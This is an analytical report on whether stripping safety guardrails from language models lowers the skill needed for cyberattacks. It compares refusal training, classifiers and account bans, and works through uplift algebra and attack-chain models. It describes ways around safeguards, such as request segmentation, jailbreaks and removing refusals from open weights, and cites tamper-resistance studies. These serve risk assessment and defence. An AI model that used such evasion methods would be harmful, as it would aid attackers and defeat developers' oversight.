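# Does removing safety guardrails from a language model lower the skill needed for cyberattacks?

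## What guardrails, skill barriers and uplift are

A large language model is a computer program trained on a large amount of text to answer questions and write software. Recent models also carry out long tasks on their own, using other programs as tools. A model that helps programmers can also help intruders, because understanding how software works includes understanding how it fails. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for well-known kinds of security flaw, which could be the owner's routine testing or the first step of a break-in. Security professionals call such tasks dual-use.

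Guardrails are the measures developers use to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The worry is that without them, people with little training could use a model to carry out attacks that used to take years of practice. Whether they could depends on what the guardrails block and what an untrained attacker lacks.

### The layers of guardrails

Large developers combine several guardrails. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes how the company prepared its GPT-6 Astra model for release, lists refusals trained into the model, automatic classifiers around it, and a slower search of the records afterwards to find abusers. OpenAI also limits who may use the model.

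Refusal training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The developer writes a policy on what the model should decline, produces example conversations that follow the policy, and trains the model on them until it usually declines that kind of request. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes this kind of measure from detection and intervention, which act on the model's inputs and outputs.

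Filters belong to that other group. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company's strongest model for general use at its release in September 2026, describes a two-stage filter. A small detector, called a probe, reads the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer) and flags anything that looks related to cyberattacks. Flagged traffic goes to a separate language model, which combines its own assessment with the probe's output to determine whether to block it. On most interfaces, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked users instead.

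Where to draw the line is a hard choice, because harmful and harmless requests shade into each other. Linder and colleagues grade requests by how much of an attack the answer would perform, and they show the grades on a single piece of code:

- Asking for syntax errors and unused imports contributes nothing to an attack.
- Asking for security flaws contributes a little.
- Asking for an exploit as well, meaning code that turns a flaw into unauthorised access or control, hands over a main component.
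- Asking the model to go on to find vulnerable machines online and run the exploit against them automates nearly the whole thing.

Anthropic set Fable 5.1's guardrail in the middle of this range. The model will look for flaws in source code for anyone, but not in compiled programs, the form in which software usually reaches its users. Anthropic drew this distinction because attackers without access to the source need to search compiled programs more often than defenders do. This kind of guardrail therefore still allows a good deal of useful help.

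An attacker can get past a filter that judges one request at a time by splitting the job into pieces that each look innocent, which Linder and colleagues call request segmentation. Account enforcement is meant to catch this by looking at what a user does over many conversations. Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that stretch over many requests. OpenAI has its model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it rates as higher risk, and developers can also ban accounts.

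Restricted access comes before all of these and limits who can use the model. OpenAI first opened Astra's most advanced security functions to a small group of testers, with a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue to follow.

Nearly all of this assumes that the model runs on computers the developer controls. Some developers instead publish the weights, which lets anyone download the model, run it privately and alter it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, explains the consequences in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Monitoring, filters and bans all require control over access, so they don't work on a private copy. Refusal training remains in the downloaded model, but users can often reverse it easily. The developer also can't fix weaknesses found later in those copies or recall them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*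 names one measure that might still work after a download, which is to leave harmful material out of the training data so that the model never acquires the dangerous ability. AISI considers it unclear how precisely that works in practice.

### Four conditions of a model

The layers can be present or absent in different combinations, and four of these come up again and again.

| Condition | What limits the answers | Who can use it |
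|---|---|---|
| Fully guarded | Refusal training, filters and account enforcement | The general public |
| Relaxed for verified defenders | Refusal training, with some filters loosened or switched off | Security professionals whom the developer has vetted |
| Helpful-only | No refusal training and no filters | The developer's staff and invited testers |
| Refusal-stripped | At most, remnants of the original refusal training | Anyone with a copy of the altered weights and a machine to run them |

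Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Mythos has looser safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable to the public and reserves Mythos for vetted users (its Cyber Verification Program now has three tiers of access). Any difference in what a user accomplishes with the two models therefore comes only from the guardrails.

When a developer reports a result "with safeguards off", the model may still be trained to refuse harmful requests, or it may have no safeguards at all. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having "more permissive" safeguards and in another as having none. But according to the same document, Mythos 5.1 still declines malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, so "none" can hardly mean that it lacks refusal training. Anthropic also runs some of its tests on a helpful-only version, a variant from the training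 process that has no safeguards.

A refusal-stripped model is an open-weight model that someone outside the developer has altered to remove its refusals. The alteration changes the weights, so it may affect the model's abilities as well as its willingness to help. Comparing the altered model with the original therefore isolates the effect of guardrails less cleanly than comparing Fable with Mythos.

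The table does not include jailbreaks, which are prompts or programs that get a guarded model to respond as if it had no safeguards. A jailbreak temporarily gives one user something close to the unguarded model, while the model stays guarded for everyone else and often for that user's next request. The easier jailbreaks are to find, the less removing the guardrails could add. If everybody could jailbreak a model in a minute, removal would change very little.

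### Attack chains and the people who attempt them

A cyberattack usually has several stages, together called the attack chain, and each stage depends on what the earlier ones yielded. Someone who wants to extort money from a company has to pick a target and learn what software it runs (reconnaissance). They then need a way in, such as a known flaw or a stolen password. Once inside one machine, they look for what else is on the network, obtain wider permissions, and move from machine to machine (lateral movement) until they reach valuable files, which they can then copy or lock.

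AISI builds practice networks, known as cyber ranges, that reproduce such chains. One, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network across about 20 machines. AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. The number of steps matters for claims about skill because help with one step changes the outcome only if the attacker can complete the others, alone or with more help.

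This report distinguishes three kinds of attacker. A *novice* has no security training. A *technical participant* has computing skill, as a programmer or network administrator might, but little or no practice in attacking systems. An *expert* is a practised specialist in offensive security. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) also uses the popular term "script kiddie" for attackers who could not exploit even a known flaw without code prepared by a more skilled person. Script kiddies have long carried out attacks, which shows that people can borrow skill from sources other than a model.

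Researchers define these groups differently. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, separates novices from technical participants, some of whom have a cybersecurity background. AISI grades tasks by the human experience they usually require. Its lowest level requires a technical background but little security knowledge, "apprentice" level requires one to three years in security, "practitioner" three to ten, and "expert" more than ten. AISI's example of someone at the lowest level is a data analyst, whom it calls a novice with some technical expertise but who is a technical participant by the definitions above. AISI's own labels have also changed, since the *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts apprentice level at under one year of experience. A finding about "novices" may therefore concern office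 workers who have never opened a command line or people who write code every day.

### Uplift and the effect of removal

*Uplift* is how much better a person does with a model than the same kind of person does without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several other meanings of the word: RAND has used it for any rise in human performance from access to AI, AISI for help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, for the change from one version of a model to the next. The paper also points out that "uplift" presupposes an improvement, whereas the effect of a treatment can be zero or negative. For example, a model that is confidently wrong can waste an attacker's time.

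The baseline for this comparison should be an attacker who has no model but can still get help elsewhere. Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean help from a model that malicious actors could not have got from other sources, such as a search engine. A sensible trial therefore lets the group without the model use the internet.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring uplift as a ratio, performance with the model divided by performance without it. The alternative is to subtract one from the other. The choice can change which group appears to gain more. For example, with invented figures, if a model raises novices' success at some task from 2 to 10 per cent and experts' from 40 to 60 per cent, novices gain more by the ratio (5 against 1.5), but experts gain more by subtraction (20 percentage points against 8). The ratio shows how many times more likely a group is to succeed with the model,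 and the difference shows how many extra successes to expect from a hundred attempts. The ratio cannot be calculated when nobody in a group succeeds unaided, which is a likely result for novices attempting a hard attack. Differences can also be added together.

That makes it possible to separate two things that discussions of unguarded models tend to run together. Take one kind of person and one task. Let N be the success rate with no model, G the rate with a guarded model, and U the rate with the same model without its guardrails. Then

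U − N = (G − N) + (U − G)

The gain from an unguarded model over no model equals the gain from a guarded model over no model plus the further gain from removing the guardrails. This further gain, U − G, is the *effect of removal*. The equation holds whatever the three rates are, so it is not an empirical finding, but it shows which quantity a given piece of evidence measures.

A car's navigation system makes the point. Imagine one that never routes a driver along private roads, and a driver who does not know the city. For an address on a public street, the driver might arrive on time on 30 days out of 100 without the device and on 90 with it. If somebody now unlocks the private roads, the figure stays at 90. The device has helped enormously and unlocking it has added nothing. Now move the address behind the gate of a private estate. The locked device never gets the driver to the door, the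 unlocked one does so on most days, and here removal accounts for the entire gain. Knowing that the device is a great help to drivers would not tell anyone which of the two cases they were looking at. (The first gain does set a ceiling, since a driver who already arrives on 90 days out of 100 can improve by 10 at most.)

The effect of removing guardrails on cyberattacks depends partly on whether they block help with the step a person is stuck on. A guarded model already helps people install ordinary software, but it may not help them write an exploit. The effect also depends on what a blocked user gets instead of an answer. Fable 5.1 falls back on an older model, so the effect of removing its guardrails is roughly the difference between the newer model's help and the older one's. That difference could be large or small, but it is smaller than the difference between the newer model's help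 and a refusal.

Most existing definitions of an uplift study omit U − G, the extra uplift from removing guardrails. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's definition, a controlled trial that compares a group with access to the model to a group without it. The reviewers criticize the developer for promising to act on "material" uplift without putting a number on it. But even with a number, such a trial would not measure U − G unless some participants had the guarded model and others had the same model without guardrails.

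This raises two questions. Is U − G clearly above zero for attacks that do real damage, and who gains most when guardrails are removed? Assistance sometimes helps weaker performers more than stronger ones and so narrows the gap between them, which is known as skill-levelling. Finding skill-levelling with guarded models would not establish that it also occurs with unguarded ones. Guardrails may well restrict novices more than experts, because splitting an attack into innocent-looking requests takes some knowledge of its parts, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its own specialists to develop a strong jailbreak. Removal would then give novices help that experts could already get for themselves. But novices may be unable to use much of what an unguarded model supplies, in which case experts would gain more.

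## How skill limits attacks, stage by stage

How much an unguarded model could help a novice depends on what stops novices now. People usually say they lack skill, a word that covers several separate abilities, and a person may have some of these and lack others.

### The parts of the skill barrier

Someone who wants to break into a company through its website first needs to know what to try. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind study by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), breaks down one common method, SQL injection, which slips database commands into a web form. The attacker has to find an input field with the right weakness, write a command that does what they want, and get it past a firewall that looks for such commands. Finding the field mostly takes knowledge, while the other two steps take working code. Creating new malware demands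 more, including an understanding of software flaws and the ability to work out how a compiled program operates. The hardest task is finding a zero-day flaw, one the software's maker does not yet know about, which can take an expert months.

Attackers also have to operate tools that other people wrote and work out what went wrong when a tool fails. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model that Google tested in this study, struggled with this. It got command options wrong and invented parameters, then either fell back on generic strategies or kept trying small variations without making progress. A human beginner would probably fail in similar ways.

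After breaking in, an intruder often has further stages of the attack to complete. These take judgement about which machines and files matter, and the intruder must avoid setting off security software. Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses*, an assessment of how AI will change the volume of attacks, warns that a model without expert hacking skill may exchange more traffic with the machines it controls than an expert human would, and so be detected.

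Finally, a financially motivated attacker has to turn access into money. Someone who has copied a hospital's records still needs to persuade somebody to pay, and then to launder the payment. Golden Gate Institute points out that the DeepMind analysis leaves out such "softer" skills.

Not every attack needs all of these abilities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes a fraud that an amateur could attempt in several days with up to $1,000. The fraudster tricks an employee into giving up access to a mailbox, finds a genuine invoice there and changes the payment details. In one of the paper's historical examples, a man diverted $470,000 by posing as a construction company employee. This kind of fraud needs no exploit, so a model that writes excellent exploits would be little help to the person attempting it.

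### Skills that novices can already borrow

Novices have long been able to get round parts of the barrier by using other people's work, as script kiddies do with prepared code. There is also a market in which criminals sell their part of an attack to others. Murray and colleagues build several of their scenarios around it:

- Initial access brokers steal passwords, usually by tricking people into installing malware, and sell them on criminal marketplaces.
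- Small groups buy those passwords, copy an organisation's data and threaten to publish it. One example is the breach of PowerSchool, an education software company, to which a 19-year-old admitted.
- Botnet owners rent out networks of hijacked machines that can flood a website with traffic.
- Ransomware developers supply affiliates with the software that locks a victim's files.

A novice with some money can often pay for access to a system instead of breaking in, and can rent malware instead of writing it. If a model writes a program that criminals already rent out, it gives the novice no ability that was out of reach before. It does save them money and the trouble of finding a trustworthy seller, which may matter a good deal to a teenager with no contacts.

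Attackers can buy tools more easily than judgement, because every network differs and a prepared tool cannot account for all the ways it will fail. Murray and colleagues modelled ransomware affiliates as groups of about ten people with resources of around $1 million, so the researchers did not think of ransomware as beginners' work, even when attackers rent the software.

### Where attackers spend their effort

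Rodriguez and colleagues tried to find out which stages hold attackers back most. They combined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, recorded by Google's Threat Intelligence Group across more than 20 countries, with incident data from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. From these they selected seven typical attack chains: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of traffic between two parties, SQL injection, zero-day attacks, and cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages that other people visit.

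The 12,000 records show what people wanted AI to do, but not what an attack costs, so the researchers asked ten offensive security experts at Google to estimate the cost of thirteen famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the SolarWinds breach. For each phase, the experts estimated how many days a median Google specialist would need to repeat it without AI tools, and any other costs. The researchers converted the days into money using a salary of $500,000 and defined a bottleneck as any phase that made up at least 10 per cent of an attack's total cost.

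| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponization (preparing the malicious code) | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control (directing the infected machines) | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives (theft, sabotage) | 5 | 17.6% |

AI help changes little at a stage that accounts for a small share of an attack's cost. If AI made installation free, attackers would save about 3 per cent on average, compared with more than a third if it made weaponization free.

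The figures are less informative about novices, though, because the experts estimated the effort a specialist would need, and a novice might never finish a task that takes a specialist two days. The researchers also picked the thirteen attacks for their exceptional damage, and one of them, SolarWinds, accounts for much of the last row. Without it, the share falls to 11 per cent.

Rodriguez and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished hacking challenges that matched the bottlenecks. It solved 11, including only one of the 12 hardest. Its success rate was 40 per cent on avoiding detection and attribution, 30 per cent on malware development, 11 per cent on reconnaissance and 6 per cent on exploiting flaws. The researchers concluded that AI mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale, and did not yet give them breakthrough abilities. These results date from early 2025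 and don't show what today's models can do. They do show that a model may not be strong where attackers need the most help, since this one was weakest at exploiting flaws, which is also where many novices are weakest.

Golden Gate Institute looks at bottlenecks in terms of how many attacks a criminal can carry out in a given time, rather than cost. A gang might break into 50 companies a month but have only enough people to negotiate with five. If a model doubles the break-ins, the gang has 100 victims but can still negotiate with only five. On this view, AI substantially raises the number of attacks only if it helps with every step that limits the rate, and even then only if defenders don't gain as much and the extra attacks don't provoke a crackdown. Some of those limits have nothing to do with skill. For instance, people who flood websites with traffic can run out of easily hijacked machines,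 and a more capable model won't increase the supply.

### A worked example

For a novice, the main uncertainty is usually whether the attack will work at all, so it helps to think in probabilities. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, each attack has five stages and the attacker must complete all of them.

| Attacker | Choose a target | Get an exploit working | Move through the network | Stay undetected | Get paid | Whole attack |
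|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3% |
| Novice, helped with the exploit | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.8% |
| Skilled attacker | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 24.7% |
| Skilled attacker, helped with the exploit | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 31.8% |

The last column is the product of the other five. Help with the exploit makes the novice six times as likely to succeed and the skilled attacker about 1.3 times as likely. The skilled attacker gains more in percentage points, 7.1 compared with 1.5 for the novice.

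Now suppose there are 10,000 novices and 200 skilled attackers, and each makes one attempt. With help, successful attacks by novices rise from 30 to 180, and those by skilled attackers rise from about 49 to 64. The novices' share of successful attacks grows from about 38% to almost 75%, even though about 98% of novices still fail.

Help at any one stage can raise the overall chance of success only by a limited amount. Raising a stage's probability of success from p to q multiplies the overall chance by q/p, and since q cannot exceed 1, the multiplier is at most 1/p. Perfect help with choosing a target would double the novices' successes from 30 to 60, while perfect help with the exploit would multiply them by ten. Perfect target selection would increase the skilled attacker's successes by only 11 per cent.

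An attack can never be more likely to succeed than its weakest stage, so a novice with perfect help everywhere except the exploit would still fail nine times out of ten. Once a model has raised the chance of success at the exploit stage to 0.6, moving through the network becomes the weakest stage, at 0.3. Some help with that stage would then do more for novices than better exploits.

### When the stages depend on each other

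Multiplying probabilities like this looks as if it assumes that the stages are independent, which they plainly are not. Someone who can write an exploit is more likely than average to find their way around a network. Murray and colleagues deal with this by using the rule for conditional probabilities. If s₁, s₂ and so on stand for success at each stage, then

P(attack succeeds) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ given s₁) × P(s₃ given s₁ and s₂) × …

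This holds even if the stages are not independent, as long as each number describes people who have already passed the earlier stages. The researchers therefore asked their experts to estimate each step assuming the previous one had succeeded.

The trouble starts when a model changes who gets that far. In the example, 0.3 was the novices' chance of moving through the network. Read as a conditional probability, it describes the one novice in ten who got the exploit working unaided, presumably one of the more capable. The model now brings another five in ten to the same point. If these people have only a 0.1 chance at the next stage, the overall probability becomes

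0.5 × (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1) × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8%

Successes by novices then rise from 30 to 80 rather than 180, because many of the people the model helps get into networks don't know what to do there. Measuring the model's help at a single stage and multiplying it through the chain, as the first version of the example did, overestimates the gain whenever this happens.

The error can also be an underestimate, because a model that helps with exploits will probably help with other stages too. Suppose it raises each of the novice's five probabilities by half. Together, these increases multiply the chance of success by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the 30 successes become 228. The skilled attacker cannot get the same benefit, since a probability of 0.9 cannot rise by half. Broad, moderate help may therefore do more for novices than excellent help at one stage. This is one reason to pay attention to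 agents that run several stages themselves.

Attackers can also try again. A novice with a 10 per cent chance of getting an exploit working would have a 41 per cent chance of at least one success in five independent tries. But the tries are unlikely to be independent if the novice misunderstands the problem in the same way each time, and repeated failures may alert the defenders. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their model. It treats each step as either a success or a failure, but in practice an intruder can get in clumsily and leave identifying traces that make later steps less likely to succeed.

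### From a single attack to a year's damage

The probability of success is only part of the risk, because a model might also change how many people attack and how often. Murray and colleagues, led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI, put these together in December 2025:

Expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

They define volume uplift as the change in the first two factors:

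Volume uplift = (attempts with AI × attackers with AI) ÷ (attempts without AI × attackers without AI)

If AI increased the number of novices attempting attacks from 10,000 to 15,000, and the attempts each made per year from one to two, volume uplift would be 3. Combined with the sixfold increase in the chance of success, that would raise successful attacks from 30 a year to 540. A laboratory trial that measured only the chance of success would miss most of this increase.

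The researchers built nine such models, from the amateur invoice fraud to espionage by a leading state. They took the baselines from past incidents and published statistics. Nobody has data on how AI would change each factor, so they asked experts to judge it from benchmarks. The experts saw a hacking task from one of two sets, Cybench or BountyBench, and estimated what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve it. They gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range, then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again.

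The researchers combined the experts' answers with a computer simulation that repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert considered plausible, and multiplies the values. The spread of the results shows how unsure the experts were.

Nine human experts made up to 50 estimates each for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts, and one human expert checked for implausible values.

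Access to the best AI of autumn 2025 raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in the amateur fraud scenario. Otherwise, the researchers found that AI did not consistently help less capable attackers more than capable ones, or the reverse. No single factor of the four drove the increases in every scenario. The researchers found no clear sign that ransomware attackers would move up to larger and better-defended victims, and the results for attacks on infrastructure were mixed.

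I would not, as it were, bet much on the missing pattern.

The comparison across attackers rests almost entirely on simulated experts, whose estimates often differed widely from those of human experts for the same scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities stayed within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. In places, the human experts estimated an increase in total damage more than ten times as large. In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated damage fell with AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' expectation that the tools would get in the way, and partly to their giving narrower ranges than the baseline had. One expert on the human panel gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The researchers advise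 against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The model also assumes that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI, so it compares an unguarded AI with no AI. Murray and colleagues usefully suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker obtains such access. They also say that robust safeguards would eliminate the harm from an AI, but that goes too far, since a guarded AI still helps with ordinary steps.

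In the earlier example of 10,000 novices and 200 skilled attackers, suppose guardrails block all help with the exploit unless the attacker bypasses them. If 20% of novices and 90% of skilled attackers can do so, there are 60 successes by novices and 62 by skilled attackers with the guarded model. Removing the guardrails adds 120 successes by novices and one or two by skilled attackers. If 90% of novices could bypass the guardrails too, removing them would add only 15 successes by novices, even though the model's help is equally useful to novices in both cases.

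### What a meaningful change could be

Rodriguez and colleagues want tests to show when a model will "meaningfully affect attack costs and potentially incidence", but they do not say how large an effect counts as meaningful. Developers' commitments can be just as vague, such as the promise to act on "material" uplift.

In the worked example, help with the exploit led to 150 additional attacks. That increase sounds material when described as making novices six times as likely to succeed, but not when described as raising their chance of success by 1.5 percentage points. Novices don't currently carry out some kinds of attack at all. Murray and colleagues give the example of script kiddies attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant, where a single success would be a meaningful change.

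Anyone setting a threshold therefore has to specify whose attacks it counts, what it compares them with, and whether it measures attempts, successes or damage. The number of successful attacks by novices is the natural measure of whether guardrails keep unskilled people out. Murray and colleagues prefer to base thresholds on damage, but the group with more extra successes may not be the one that does more extra damage. If a novice's success costs the victim $20,000 and a skilled attacker's costs $1 million, the novices' 150 extra successes do $3 million of damage, and the skilled attackers' 14 do $14 million.

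## What changes in a model when its guardrails are removed

Guardrails control a model's willingness, meaning how often it attempts a task instead of refusing. They don't supply its ability, meaning how often it succeeds at what it attempts, so removing them can't give a model knowledge it lacks. A model that can't write an exploit for a modern web browser still can't do so once it stops refusing, and its user gets a failed attempt instead of a refusal. In the example of the 10,000 novices, the extra attacks would appear only if the model could write the exploit.

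### Willingness and ability

Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, shows that a model can attempt some attacks without having the skill to complete them. When British and American government agencies tested it, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. On a set of 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target. The most capable comparison models did so on an average of 20 tasks. Removing any refusals K3 has would presumably have left its score at zero.

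Most guarded models refuse more than K3 did, but they seldom refuse everything they should. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model that refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests, averaged over several categories of harm, and complies with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. Removing its guardrails would make no difference to the roughly one in nine harmful requests it already answers, but it might improve the model's results on some legitimate work, since the model fails to comply with nearly one in five harmless requests.

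A little algebra helps to keep these effects apart. For one person and one task, let r be the chance that the guarded model refuses, and a the chance that the person succeeds if the model helps. Let b be the chance that the person succeeds with whatever they turn to after a refusal, such as an older model or a search engine. The success rate with the guarded model is then

G = (1 − r)a + rb

Removing the guardrails may also damage the model. If the damage lowers the success rate by d, then U = a − d, and the effect of removal is

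U − G = r(a − b) − d

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model refuses a task 90 per cent of the time, and that a user succeeds 60 per cent of the time with its help and 10 per cent of the time with the alternative. If the damage from removing the guardrails lowers the success rate with the model's help by 2 percentage points, removal raises the user's overall success rate from 15 to 58 per cent. The formula applies to one task at a time, and an average refusal rate over many tasks can be misleading because guardrails may block one kind of request nearly always and another kind never.

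### What removal costs in ability

An intrusion in November 2026 allowed an unusually direct comparison of a model with and without its guardrails. Prime Intellect, a company that sells access to open models it runs on its own machines, offered customers DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model. Faisal (2026) reports in *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* that on 8 November someone replaced it with a copy that had its refusals removed and whose weights were publicly available. The copy answered customers until 10 November. The intruder changed nothing else in the set-up, so the weights were the only difference.

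Prime Intellect afterwards ran three safety benchmarks, which are collections of harmful requests, on the original and on the copy.

| Benchmark | Requests | Refusals by the original | Refusals by the altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 240 | 198 | 0 |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 98 | 1 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 304 | 2 |

Faisal also reports identical scores for the two versions on two tests of ability. GPQA Diamond is a set of advanced science questions, and τ-bench tests whether a model can use tools and follow rules. A customer who checked the service with an ordinary ability test would not have noticed the change. In the formula, r fell from between 82 and 98 per cent, depending on the benchmark, to almost zero, and d was too small to detect.

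That is one altered copy of one model, and people can also alter models badly. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine ways of altering 21 small open-weight models. The researchers scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving credit for being specific and convincing as well as for complying. For each combination of model and method, they tried many settings and kept the version with the highest harmfulness score among those that lost no more than 10 per cent of their original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

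All 21 models had at least one version that scored above 0.74 within that limit. When the researchers maximised harmfulness without the limit, some models lost much of their general ability. Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, fell from 59 per cent on MMLU-Pro to 18 per cent, whereas the limit would have kept it at about 53 per cent. Hossain and colleagues warn that such a model can look dangerous on a safety benchmark while being too damaged to give anyone practical help. Counting refusals, as Prime Intellect did, would not reveal this damage, because a damaged model doesn't refuse either.

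In the study's results, a model's willingness to answer harmful requests was also distinct from its ability to answer them well. The researchers compared instruction-following versions of Meta's Llama 3 with the base versions they were built from. After alteration, the two refused about equally often, but the instruction-following versions usually got higher harmfulness scores, apparently because their answers were better. Another model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, scored 0.64 before alteration and 0.90 afterwards, so much of its harmfulness was already present.

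Most of the models were far smaller than those that worry governments. In preliminary tests on two larger models, the biggest with 70 billion parameters, the team could alter them about as effectively. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 552 billion, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. Prime Intellect's result suggests that size doesn't protect that model from alteration either.

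Developers have so far had little success in training refusals that survive alteration. None of the defences that Hossain and colleagues tested withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. One lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45 to 18 per cent before any attack. Another, tuned against a deliberately weak attack, reduced the harmfulness score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B. Such protection might stop a novice from altering a model at home, but it would do much less once a more skilled person had altered the model and posted it online for others to download.

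### General benchmarks and hacking

None of these ability tests involves hacking, and a model's general scores can be a poor guide to its hacking ability. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 scored close to leading Western models on popular benchmarks but far behind them in an independent British test of cyber ability. OhmyNews' *더 강력하고 더 저렴해진 딥시크 V4.1 플래시*, a Korean article, reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored highest of the compared models on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, but scored 30.0 on Terminal-Bench 3.0, where Claude Opus 5 scored 43.3. The original model therefore had some hacking ability before it was altered, and an unchanged science score does not prove that the altered copy kept all of it.

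There is some indirect evidence that it kept most. When an alteration lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by at least 10 per cent, Hossain and colleagues found similar losses in coding, mathematics, conversation and instruction-following in 79 to 89 per cent of cases. This suggests that damage tends to be broad, and broad damage would probably have shown up in Prime Intellect's two tests. But the finding covers only models with a visible general loss, so an alteration could still harm one narrow skill and nothing else. Running CyberGym on both versions of V4.1 Flash would be a much better test, provided the researchers recorded the tasks that the original refused separately from those that it tried and failed.

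### Taking out ability instead

Moonshot tried to leave some hacking ability out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced in October 2026, instead of relying on refusals that users can strip from downloaded weights. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* explains that Moonshot removed material on hacking and flaw-finding from two phases of training but kept the general programming material. The two phases were mid-training, in which the model learns from further text, and reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

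The company then compared the result with a similar version trained without these measures. On an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent and the unfiltered version 90.5, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. No outside body has verified these figures. If they are accurate, filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, so filtering seems to have limited the improvement, which fits Moonshot's stated aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company concedes that the model can still find security flaws but rates it below other advanced models at this, according to ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026).

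The modest drop is not very surprising. Anthropic made no special effort to train Claude Sonnet 5 for hacking and thinks any hacking skill it has probably comes from its general capabilities. If models usually acquire the skill this way, a developer who keeps a model good at programming will also keep much of its hacking ability. Deeper filtering might remove more of that ability, but it would make the model increasingly less useful to programmers.

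These 9.5 points are a difference in a, the success rate when the model tries, and not an effect of removing guardrails. Someone who strips the refusals from K3.1 Pro gets a model that succeeds in 81 per cent of its attempts, because the alteration can't add skills the model never learned. Further training on hacking tasks would add ability, but it takes suitable data and computing power and is a larger project than stopping a model from refusing. A study that did both and compared the result with the original model would overstate the effect of removing guardrails alone.

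A model's guardrails may also limit other models trained on its outputs. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable, a practice known as distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain K3's weakness at exploits. That explanation is plausible because Fable's filters block most exploit work, so its outputs would contain few exploits for K3 to learn from. But the distillation claim is an allegation, and K3 could instead be weak at exploits because Moonshot didn't train it much on them.

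### One model under two levels of safeguards

Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it released in June 2026, are the same underlying model, so d is zero when the two are compared. It says the same of their 5.1 successors.

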